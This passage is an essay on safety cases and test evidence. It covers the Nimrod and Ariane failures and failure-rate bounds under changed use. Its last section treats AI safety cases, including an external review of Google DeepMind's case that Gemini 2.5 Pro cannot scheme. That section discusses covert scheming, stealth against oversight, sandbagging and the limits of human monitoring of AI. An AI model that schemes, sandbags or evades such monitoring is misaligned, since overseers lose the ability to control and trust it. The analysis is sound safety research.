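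There is no sign that this made the Tornado unsafe, and the safety case for a fleet already in service needs a starting point. But people can mistake recording an old approval for checking it. Haddon-Cave calls such work "archaeology". John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose advice he endorsed, thought it counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case that should have been written decades earlier. They recommended starting with the hazards in current operation and asking which lacked adequate controls.

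Software standards can also make it easy to inherit assumptions. The international standard IEC 61508 allows developers to reuse software that they claim is "proven in use". A contributor to an engineers' mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, considers the standard's evidence requirements weak. The phrase also doesn't specify which use proved the software. For example, the Ariane 4's inertial units were proven in use, but not on the Ariane 5's trajectory.

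Inherited approval explains the boats and the rocket better than it explains the Nimrod. BAE made a new list of the Nimrod's hazards and recorded that it had not resolved many of them. The reviewers later took the old approval as a reason not to worry about these gaps.

### Information in one place, responsibility in another

Someone needs to check an assumption once the system is in service, but making a person responsible is not enough if they lack the necessary information. The leader of the Nimrod project team was formally responsible for airworthiness, but he depended on BAE for the analysis and on QinetiQ for an independent check, and had little access to the crews' knowledge of daily use. Those responsible therefore lacked information held by people who had no role in the safety case. The Patriot's project office and crews were in much the same position.

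Assumptions often go unchecked because they are not written down. *Safety Case Development*, a study of industrial safety cases, found that the cases usually depended on a few people who knew the system in depth. The assumptions behind design decisions stayed in those people's heads, or appeared in the case without a clear link to the argument. The researchers always had to add notes and cross-references before they could find the argument, though it often proved convincing once they had. When the people who know the system leave, their successors don't know what would make the case's conclusion false.

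Audits can leave assumptions unchecked. At the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, a former railway inspector complained that auditors chased "paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They asked whether an operator was following its accepted safety case, but seldom whether the safety case suited the circumstances. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have passed the *Lady D*, because its crew had counted 25 people and the certificate allowed 25.

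The traditional view of a safety case also discourages revision. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes conventional assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, as static arguments for approving a system before it enters service. On that view, if operating experience forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid from the start. Engineers who propose an update are therefore admitting that the original approval was wrong, which gives them a reason not to propose one, even when the system was safe at first and only its use has changed.

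Under British military guidance, changed use is now a reason for fresh analysis. AAPWG, a working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft that has been modified or has served for some time will probably need a new zonal hazard analysis of the whole airframe. In this analysis, engineers check each compartment for items that endanger each other, such as a hot duct beside a fuel pipe.

### What a check costs

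The Ministry of Defence was under severe financial pressure while the Nimrod safety case was being prepared. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, describes a target for the ministry's logistics organisation to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, gave up full airworthiness audits and removed a senior tier of airworthiness supervision above the project team. The team's leader said he felt "abandoned" after that last change.

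In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its previous level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Demand then rose with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but its replacement was late, so the old aircraft had to keep flying.

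Haddon-Cave considers these pressures a significant cause of the accident and argues that they partly explain the project team's failures without excusing them. He is probably right that they distracted the team's senior members. But it does not follow that the ministry could not afford a proper check. It paid more than £400,000 for a safety case that missed the danger, and somebody who knew the aircraft could have inspected the bay for a fraction of that. The checks that the Army and the Ariane partners missed were also cheap.

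Acting on the result of a check can be much harder than doing the check. If the project team had classed H73 as unacceptable, it might have had to modify or ground aircraft in the middle of two wars. Kelly describes "apologetic" safety cases, in which the writers explain away an uncomfortable finding so that nobody has to consider a redesign. On this account, people avoid an easy check because one of its possible results would be too disruptive. This fits the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave's evidence points at least as much to inattention, since some people had not read the reports and so could hardly have been avoiding what was in them.

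### Writing to support a decision already made

The Nimrod was already in service when work on its safety case began, and nobody expected that work to lead to its withdrawal from service. Haddon-Cave says that military safety cases of the time were self-fulfilling because they argued that a system was safe without examining why it might not be. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the same risk for new systems. If developers write the safety case at the end of a project, it comes too late to influence the design, and they are under pressure to show that the finished product is safe.

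Such pressure produces confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The Nimrod's record only partly fits this explanation. A biased analyst would probably have argued the hazards away, but BAE left two-fifths of them open. The bias is easier to see in the project team's subsequent grading of the duct hazard as tolerable, on what Haddon-Cave calls a "manifestly inadequate" basis. Haste and poor supervision could also explain that grade, and the published findings do not separate them from bias.

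Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the risks. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. A new name seems unlikely to achieve much by itself. Involving operators and maintainers addresses the problem more directly, because they see the aircraft in use and could have reported that it leaked.

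### Leveson's critique and the replies

Leveson objects to safety cases themselves as well as to their misuse. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) begins with the wide differences between certification regimes in the evidence they require and in how officials reach a decision. Her best-known criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. A safety case can also lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be acting as adversaries, according to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Rae and Ladkin, 2014), an exchange on an engineers' mailing list.

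She has also warned of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives the Nimrod as the example.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, replied to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aviation designs do not suffer from it badly. The contributor who criticised IEC 61508 made a similar point. He had seen companies present the same evidence for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and under safety case regimes, and he saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached it.

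The 737 MAX, which crashed four years after Ladkin's message, weakens his example because Boeing did not pass its alarming simulator result on to the regulator, so civil aviation has its own version of the problem. It still supports his conclusion, because the aircraft was certified without a British-type safety case, so abolishing safety cases would not remove the problem.

Another participant in the mailing-list discussion described a different bias, in which reviewers may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it. This explains the approval of the Nimrod safety case better than confirmation bias does, since QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read.

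Most defenders of safety cases concede that many are bad and blame poor practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes cases that end up as "shelf-ware" because the people writing them saw their task as producing a document. Haddon-Cave still calls the method "invaluable". Defenders argue that developers know far more about their product than regulators do, and that a safety case obliges them to share that knowledge. In slides from 2011, Kelly writes that assumptions and implicit judgements in the evidence need to be stated explicitly and argued, so that others can challenge them.

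The defence is right that writing an assumption down makes it easier to challenge. The 140-pound passenger weight was hard to challenge partly because it was buried in a rule. But writing an assumption down only helps if somebody has the job of challenging it. The assumption about pilots' reactions on the 737 MAX was in writing for years. Kelly himself warns that safety cases need one person with the skill to build the argument and another with the skill to attack it, and that organisations too often lack the second.

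Blaming poor practice is also only a partial defence of safety cases. If competent organisations regularly use a method badly, it is less useful to them, even if others could use it well. A fair assessment would compare their results with how well the same organisations would have done under detailed rules or independent testing. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for the Nimrod or any other system described here.

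### Do safety cases work?

The strongest-sounding evidence for safety cases comes from the North Sea. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) says that major accidents kept happening there but have stopped since the safety case regime began. He argues that operators who own a safety case can fit their precautions to their own installation, while uniform regulation can be counterproductive.

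A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that safety cases work, because governments usually introduce them after a disaster, when accidents have been unusually bad and some improvement is likely anyway. The Piper Alpha explosion also led to new equipment, a new regulator and closer attention from managers, and any of these could account for the improvement. The Nimrod safety case is equally weak evidence that safety cases don't work, because it is a single badly made example and we can't tell from it how many others prevented accidents.

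NASA commissioned some of the more systematic work on assurance cases. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples from a range of industries, classified how people had used them and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their 2017 report on what it means for assurance cases to "work" sets out many of the benefits that proponents claim. These reports help explain what a safety case is supposed to do. But twelve examples of use cannot show whether accidents are rarer where engineers write assurance cases, since that would require a comparison with similar systems that lack them.

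Sujan and colleagues cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulatory oversight. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of them. It lists four common criticisms: weak guidance on building arguments, confirmation bias, dependence on the local regulatory culture, and poor ways of expressing uncertainty. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, nevertheless places assurance cases at the strong end of a scale that runs from bare assertion through testing and analysis. The scale ranks kinds of reasoning, not accident rates.

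Better accident statistics may never show whether safety cases work, because serious accidents are rare and regulators normally impose safety cases on a whole industry at once. Researchers could more easily test the smaller claim that explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. They could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a system, listing the assumptions for one group and leaving them implicit for the other, and count how many false assumptions each group found. The test would be realistic only if the reviewers had as little time as real ones do and a safety case as long as the Nimrod's.

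## How much does a test result prove when the pattern of use changes?

A test measures how often a system fails under the mixture of uses in the test. If people later use the system differently, its failure rate can rise tenfold or more even though the system hasn't changed. Simple algebra gives an upper limit on the rise if the test included every kind of use and the new frequency of each is known. A test result gives almost no information about how often the system will fail in a kind of use that wasn't tested.

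### The operational profile

An operational profile lists the kinds of use a system gets and the share of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to compile one so that developers could divide their work and tests among functions according to how often people use them. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone product called Fone Follower. Answered voice calls for customers without a pager made up 18 per cent of its operations, unanswered ones 17 per cent, and fax calls 15 per cent.

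Each kind of use has its own failure rate. The failure rate of the whole system is the average of these rates, weighted by share:

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Here m is the number of kinds of use, p₁ is the share of the first kind, and q₁ is the probability that a use of that kind fails.

Suppose that 99 per cent of uses are short and fail once in 100,000, while 1 per cent are long and fail once in 1,000. Then

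Q = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199

or about 0.00002. If long uses grow to 20 per cent of the total,

Q = 0.80 × 0.00001 + 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.000208

or about 0.00021, which is ten times higher.

| Kind of use | Old share | Failures per million uses | New share | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 99% | 9.9 | 80% | 8 |
| Long | 1% | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 19.9 | 100% | 208 |

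Long uses already caused half of the failures when they made up only 1 per cent of all uses. An engineer who had only the overall failure rate could not have known this.

The same sum works for language models. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites scores for GPT-4o of 90.9 per cent on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2 per cent on another. Someone whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten would get a wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would be 41 per cent. (The scores are real, but the proportions are invented.)

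### An upper limit on the rise

An engineer who knows the old failure rate and the share of each kind of use before and after the change can calculate an upper limit on the new failure rate without knowing which uses fail. The engineer divides each kind's new share by its old share, then multiplies the old failure rate by the largest of these ratios to get the limit.

The proof is short. If a kind of use had the share p and now has the share p′, its contribution to the total changes from pq to

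p′q = (p′ / p) × pq

No contribution grows by more than the largest ratio, so their sum can't either.

In the example, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8, for short uses and 0.20 / 0.01, or 20, for long ones. The limit is therefore 20 × 0.0000199, or about 0.0004, nearly twice the true new rate. The new rate reaches the limit only if all the failures under the old pattern came from the kind of use that grew most, and here about half came from short uses.

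If a kind of use was absent from the old profile, its old share is zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose a third kind appears and makes up 1 per cent of uses. If it always fails, it adds 10,000 failures per million uses, about 500 times the old total, and nothing in the old record rules this out. The Patriot's designers expected runs of a few hours, so a run of 100 hours was practically a new kind of use.

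The limit also holds only if each kind of use keeps the same failure rate. Suppose "long" means anything over an hour, and a typical long use grows from two hours to twenty. The shares of short and long uses stay the same, but long uses may fail much more often.

A test result may not hold if a model receives different information in use, even when the questions are the same. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on the same 200 questions under six conditions. High-risk errors made up 12.0 per cent of answers when the models worked from memory and 2.6 per cent when they received clean evidence. A usage profile that listed only the questions would miss this difference. No real service could guarantee clean evidence, so a test that supplied it would make a model look safer than it would be in use.

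### What a clean test shows

Engineers have to estimate failure rates from tests, and a safety-critical system normally has to get through its final test without failing. That doesn't make its failure rate zero. If each use fails with probability q, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − q)ⁿ

This probability falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3 / n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If the true rate were higher than 3 / n, the test would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 3 / n the 95 per cent upper limit. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

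After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 / 3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. Engineers multiply the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same method to estimate the risk from a language model in service. At ten million uses a day, 3,000 clean trials are consistent with up to 10,000 failures a day.

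The true number of daily failures may be far lower, or zero. But a system that would fail 10,000 times a day has about a one in twenty chance of passing this test, and one that would fail 2,300 times a day has an even chance. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would require 30 million trials without a failure.

Very small tests are almost useless for predicting how often a model will fail when the pattern of use changes. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7 per cent of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure in three attempts. But a prompt that causes a failure one time in ten has a 73 per cent chance of causing none in three independent attempts.

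### When the test and real use have different profiles

The 3 / n limit applies only to the profile tested. If 3,000 clean trials followed the old profile in the example, only 30 of them were long uses. The same rule works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages, and for long uses it gives a limit of 3 / 30, or 10 per cent. If long uses then grow to 20 per cent of the total, they alone could bring the overall failure rate to 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The limit therefore rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. This 20-fold increase equals the largest ratio of new share to old for any type of use.

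Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, proved that if a system has passed all its tests, a change in the pattern of use multiplies the upper confidence limit on its probability of failure per demand by at most the largest ratio of any class's new share of demands to its share of the tests. Their example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, with only 6 tests (0.2 per cent) in the rarest class. Under the tested profile, the 95 per cent confidence limit is about 0.001.

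Suppose the share of the rarest class rises by ten percentage points, to 10.2 per cent. The ratio is 10.2 / 0.2 = 51, which puts the limit at 0.051. The exact figure is 0.040, about 40 times the original, because the simple rule gives too high a limit when a class has very few tests. Six clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of 39 per cent in that class, and 10.2 per cent of 39 per cent is 4 per cent. The 3,000 tests now provide only about as much evidence as 3,000 / 51, or 59, tests run under the new profile.

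This calculation is easy to get wrong. Bishop and Povyakalo show that an earlier formula gives a limit of 0.002 in their example, about a twentieth of the correct figure.

The remedy is to test rare kinds of use more often than their share requires. With 300 extra clean tests in the rarest class, the original limit still holds after this change. The worst ten-point rise is then in another class, and raises the limit to only about 2.3 times the original. With 300 extra clean tests in every class, 1,500 in all, the original limit holds after any change in which no class gains more than ten percentage points.

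For short and long uses, testers could split the 3,000 tests evenly. If all of them succeed, the limit is 3 / 1,500 = 0.002 for every possible mixture of the two. That is twice the original limit under the old profile, but a tenth of the limit that the proportional test gave after long uses became more common. The limit rises when the tests must be split among more kinds of use. With 50 kinds, an even split leaves 60 tests for each, and the limit is 3 / 60 = 0.05.

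Bishop and Povyakalo suggest that the extra testing will usually be modest. In their example, 50 very rare classes get at least 5 tests each, which adds no more than 250 tests to a programme of 4,600. But this gives little protection, because five tests in 4,600 preserve the original limit only while each of those classes stays below about 0.1 per cent of use.

Musa's advice to test each function in proportion to its use is efficient if the pattern of use stays the same. If the pattern may change, this advice leaves the fewest tests for rarely used functions, where an increase in use could do the most harm.

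### Independence, representative tests and detection

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are independent, they represent real use, and somebody would notice a failure. The IEC 61508 standard makes all three assumptions when it recommends this kind of statistical testing.

The protection system of a nuclear reactor comes close to meeting them. The British station Sizewell B has a computer-based system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. Engineers ran it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000. Such a system normally resets after a shutdown, so each test can start from the same state. Testers can also easily see whether it has shut the reactor down. Representing real use is the hard part, because some emergencies are so rare that nobody knows their share accurately. If engineers assume that a class makes up one emergency in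 a million when the true figure could be one in 10,000, the limit could be too low by a factor of about 100.

Repeated tests on the same person or the same question are often not independent. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, pooled three clinical trials in which 2,424 young children received 10,249 treatments with a dental varnish, and found no harmful effects. If every treatment counts as an independent test, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3 / 10,249, or about 1 in 3,400. But a child who tolerates the first treatment will probably tolerate the fourth. If each child always reacts in the same way, there were only 2,424 independent tests, and the limit is about 1 in 800. With no reactions to compare, the researchers couldn't estimate how similar a child's responses were, so they calculated the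 limit for three assumed levels of similarity.

The gap can be much wider for AI systems because questions are so easy to repeat. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), models read the official hazard codes of nine chemicals from images of web pages, ten times for each chemical. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. If the runs are independent, the limit is 3 / 90, or about 3 per cent. If a model always gives the same result for the same chemical, there were only nine trials, and the limit is 28 per cent (calculated with the full formula, because the 3 / n rule is too rough for nine trials). The second assumption may be closer to the truth, since all seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from a single chemical.

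Conversations create another kind of dependence, because earlier answers affect later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* by assuming that every task starts in a new session without memory. They say their method does not suit long conversations or AI agents whose tasks depend on earlier ones.

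More tests reduce random error, but Zhao points out that they do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile or a wrong assumption of independence. The nine chemicals were not a random sample, so even a million runs on them without a failure would set no limit for other chemicals.

Testers looking for faults usually choose hard or suspicious cases on purpose, so their tests don't represent normal use. This is a good way to improve a system, but the number of faults found is a poor predictor of how often the system will fail. A study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

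A figure such as 5,000 years also applies only to one operational profile. The software fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 could have remained in the Ariane 4 indefinitely without causing a failure, because the Ariane 4 flew a different trajectory.

Detection can be the weakest of the three conditions. The varnish trials counted health problems that led to a medical visit within a set period after treatment, about one to two weeks at most. They could not rule out milder effects and were less likely to detect later ones. With language models, evaluators must even choose what counts as a failure. The 2026 stress-testing study uses three definitions, from harmful answers only to a broad one that includes gibberish, and each gives a different estimate of how many failures to expect in service.

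### Failures too rare to test for

The best-known reliability target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system failing at that rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has several critical systems, so the chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet is higher.

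Their calculation starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free, but only about a 1 in 11 chance that the next 10,000 will be. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

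Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

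Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at normal speed takes as long as flying. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 16 days. This is partly why statistical testing is practical for a reactor protection system, which rarely has to act.

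Finding and repairing faults doesn't make up for the limits of test evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini report data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less.

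Engineers can add other evidence, such as a developer's record with similar products. But if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one about a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Anyone who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must already have believed something almost as strong before the test.

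These calculations concern systems with few copies. A service with ten million uses a day collects 30 million uses in three days. If none fails and the other conditions hold, that is enough to support an upper limit on the failure rate of one a day. Large-scale operation can therefore supply evidence that no laboratory could, but only after release, when users are already exposed to any failures. Developers who want an answer earlier have to extrapolate, as AI researchers do when they forecast rare behaviour from smaller tests.

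Littlewood and Strigini prefer to avoid depending on software that has to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its developers believed it to be. If a plant needed more protection than that, a separate safety system had to provide it.

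## What do AI safety assessments assume about deployment?

An AI safety assessment makes assumptions about who will use the system, how often and for how long, which tools it can access, and what software surrounds it. It also assumes that certain safeguards are on, that the model will stay much the same, and that the conclusion will hold for some period. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers examined in 2026, left several of these conditions open. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that would require similar arguments before its largest training runs, but the guidelines do not cover deployment.

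### From the 2024 proposals to current work

In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. each proposed safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Buhl et al. expected developers to use them when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators to use them when checking compliance. They also thought writing out the argument would help people find weaknesses in a risk assessment.

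One type of safety argument, called inability, is that the model is too weak to do the harm in question. This argument relies on assumptions about use, because a model's abilities depend partly on what people give it. A model may fail a task when it can only answer questions, but succeed once it has a search engine, a memory and a hundred attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute took up safety cases as a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published "sketches" and templates that build on Clymer's framework, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety policies.

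A sketch shows what a safety case might look like if researchers could fill its gaps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns an AI agent that developers train to be honest by having AI systems argue against each other. It makes four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
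- The deployment context can tolerate some errors.

The first two claims are about the agent and its training. The last two are about what happens after release, and no test before release can settle them.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026 a team of six led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each member had spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

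The safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. If so, the company only has to show that the model lacks one of these abilities. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks meant to stand in for each ability and concluded that the model fell short.

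The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that important parts of the safety case lack justification. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a method they took from Leveson to counter confirmation bias.

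Even after reading the company's safety framework and the model's published description, the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or whether it was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Much of their criticism depends on that choice, because a manager deciding whether to deploy a model needs a full hazard analysis, which a research paper can reasonably leave out.

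The reviewers also saw only what Google DeepMind had published, so their findings apply to the public case. The company may have a hazard analysis and a detailed system description that it did not publish. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, and say its gaps reflect the state of the field.

### What counts as severe harm

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of either thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could count as safe under that framework but unsafe by the reviewers' threshold.

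The choice of threshold affects the reviewers' strongest objection. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked threat model or case studies behind this premise. They answered it with two accidents in which people caused great damage without hiding anything:

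- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in the UK alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss does not count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition because it is less than half their $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage does count, although the UK estimate is about a hundredth of the financial damage in OpenAI's definition. Both accidents show that ordinary controls can let a single bad change through, but Google DeepMind did not supply the definition needed to determine whether they refute its premise.

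The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities, considering whether the results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness.

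These grades are judgements, and the reviewers gave no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members who did this work found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful. The grades differ because the tests are direct evidence about the tasks they contain, while applying them to deployment requires assuming that real use resembles those tasks. The company also did not prove that the model had not sandbagged, or deliberately performed below its ability.

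### Users, running time and tools

The safety case applies to "internal deployment", but Google DeepMind does not specify which teams would use the model or what for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the phrase covered Google as a whole, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A misbehaving model used by a small research team could probably affect only that team's work, whereas one that helps to write Chrome could affect a large share of the world's computers. The reviewers rated the case as highly critical partly because they allowed for this wider use.

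OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a risk process that mainly covers models released to outside users. It also covers models used only inside the company in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. The other company's safety case covers only internal use, so a reader who heard only that both companies had assessed their models for safety would not know that the assessments cover different kinds of deployment.

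Whether a small error rate is acceptable depends on how long and how often people use the system. The debate sketch claims only that its agent is mostly honest, so it needs a setting where some errors are tolerable. In a heavily used service, even a rare error happens many times a day. That is acceptable if people notice each error and can undo its effects, but not if a single error could cause irreversible harm.

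The length of a single task matters too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model for long-running tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

Google DeepMind also left unclear what "the AI model" includes. It could mean just the language model, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory, protective filters and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out a task in many steps). This leaves open what the assessment assumes about what the model can reach and the software around it. A team that connects an assessed model to new tools may believe that the safety case still covers it, and the published text does not rule this out.

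In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Auditors can check this condition because a training system either has a live connection or doesn't.

### Safeguards, updates and expiry dates

Google DeepMind's argument about stealth assumes that people oversee the model about as well as they oversee employees, but the company does not describe in practical terms what that oversight involves. The reviewers think the comparison with employees is weak, because an AI system works faster, can produce more than people can realistically read, and may make the same mistake in many copies at once. People who supervise machines also come to trust them too much and grow tired of alerts. A team can run ten times as many copies of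 a model without adding supervisors, whereas an employer with ten times as many staff would normally hire more managers.

OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal setting where they use tools. An assessment that assumes monitoring therefore holds only in those settings, and people who use it need to know which settings are not monitored.

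Many organisations build their systems on a model that another company owns and can update without notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that this undermines the assumption that a system will stay as it was when it was certified. The tour operator on Lake George knew it had changed the *Ethan Allen* when it fitted a wooden canopy, but an organisation that uses another company's model may not know that the model has changed.

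A typical assessment assumes that nobody changes the model during deployment, but the debate sketch relies on continued training to keep the agent honest. The sketch would be in doubt if that training stopped.

A safety case should also state how long its conclusion holds and justify that period. According to the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, if a model stays below an alert threshold in Google DeepMind's tests, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will also stay below the dangerous level. This assumption depends on abilities growing slowly enough between tests.

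The reviewers consider this a fundamental problem, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. The model is safe because it lacks these abilities, but the developer is working to improve them. Passenger weights rose unintentionally over decades, whereas an AI company increases its models' abilities on purpose and knows when it has done so. The reviewers want safety cases to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate them.

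### Release and development

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think most work on AI safety cases starts too late. Developers test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Bird-strike tests confirm those decisions but could not replace them.

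They also question the reasoning behind the 2024 proposals, which cited the use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries. That precedent supports the proposals only if AI developers adopt those industries' techniques. If developers take only the name and write an argument about test results at the end, the record of nuclear plants and railways is not evidence of whether this approach will work. The criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who wrote that they focused on deployment decisions, though they added that their framework could also apply to training decisions. Feakins and his co-authors acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the whole life of a system.

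Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards while they can still change the model. For example, a company worried that a model might help someone build a chemical weapon could alter the training instead of only testing the result. Hilton and colleagues implied in earlier work that arguments about an organisation's culture matter mainly for weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues take the opposite view, that a careful organisation matters even more when a model is capable and poorly understood.

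Lee and colleagues help to explain a weakness in the comparison with aircraft engines. Aircraft engineers build to a specification and can usually predict what a design change will do. AI developers train a model on huge amounts of data and discover afterwards what it can do, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence about the model's behaviour. However, the case for recording assumptions about use early still seems strong. A development team decides what tasks to train for and what tools to provide, and it could write down the intended use then with little effort. If it waits until release, the people writing the safety case have to reconstruct that intention, as Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod.

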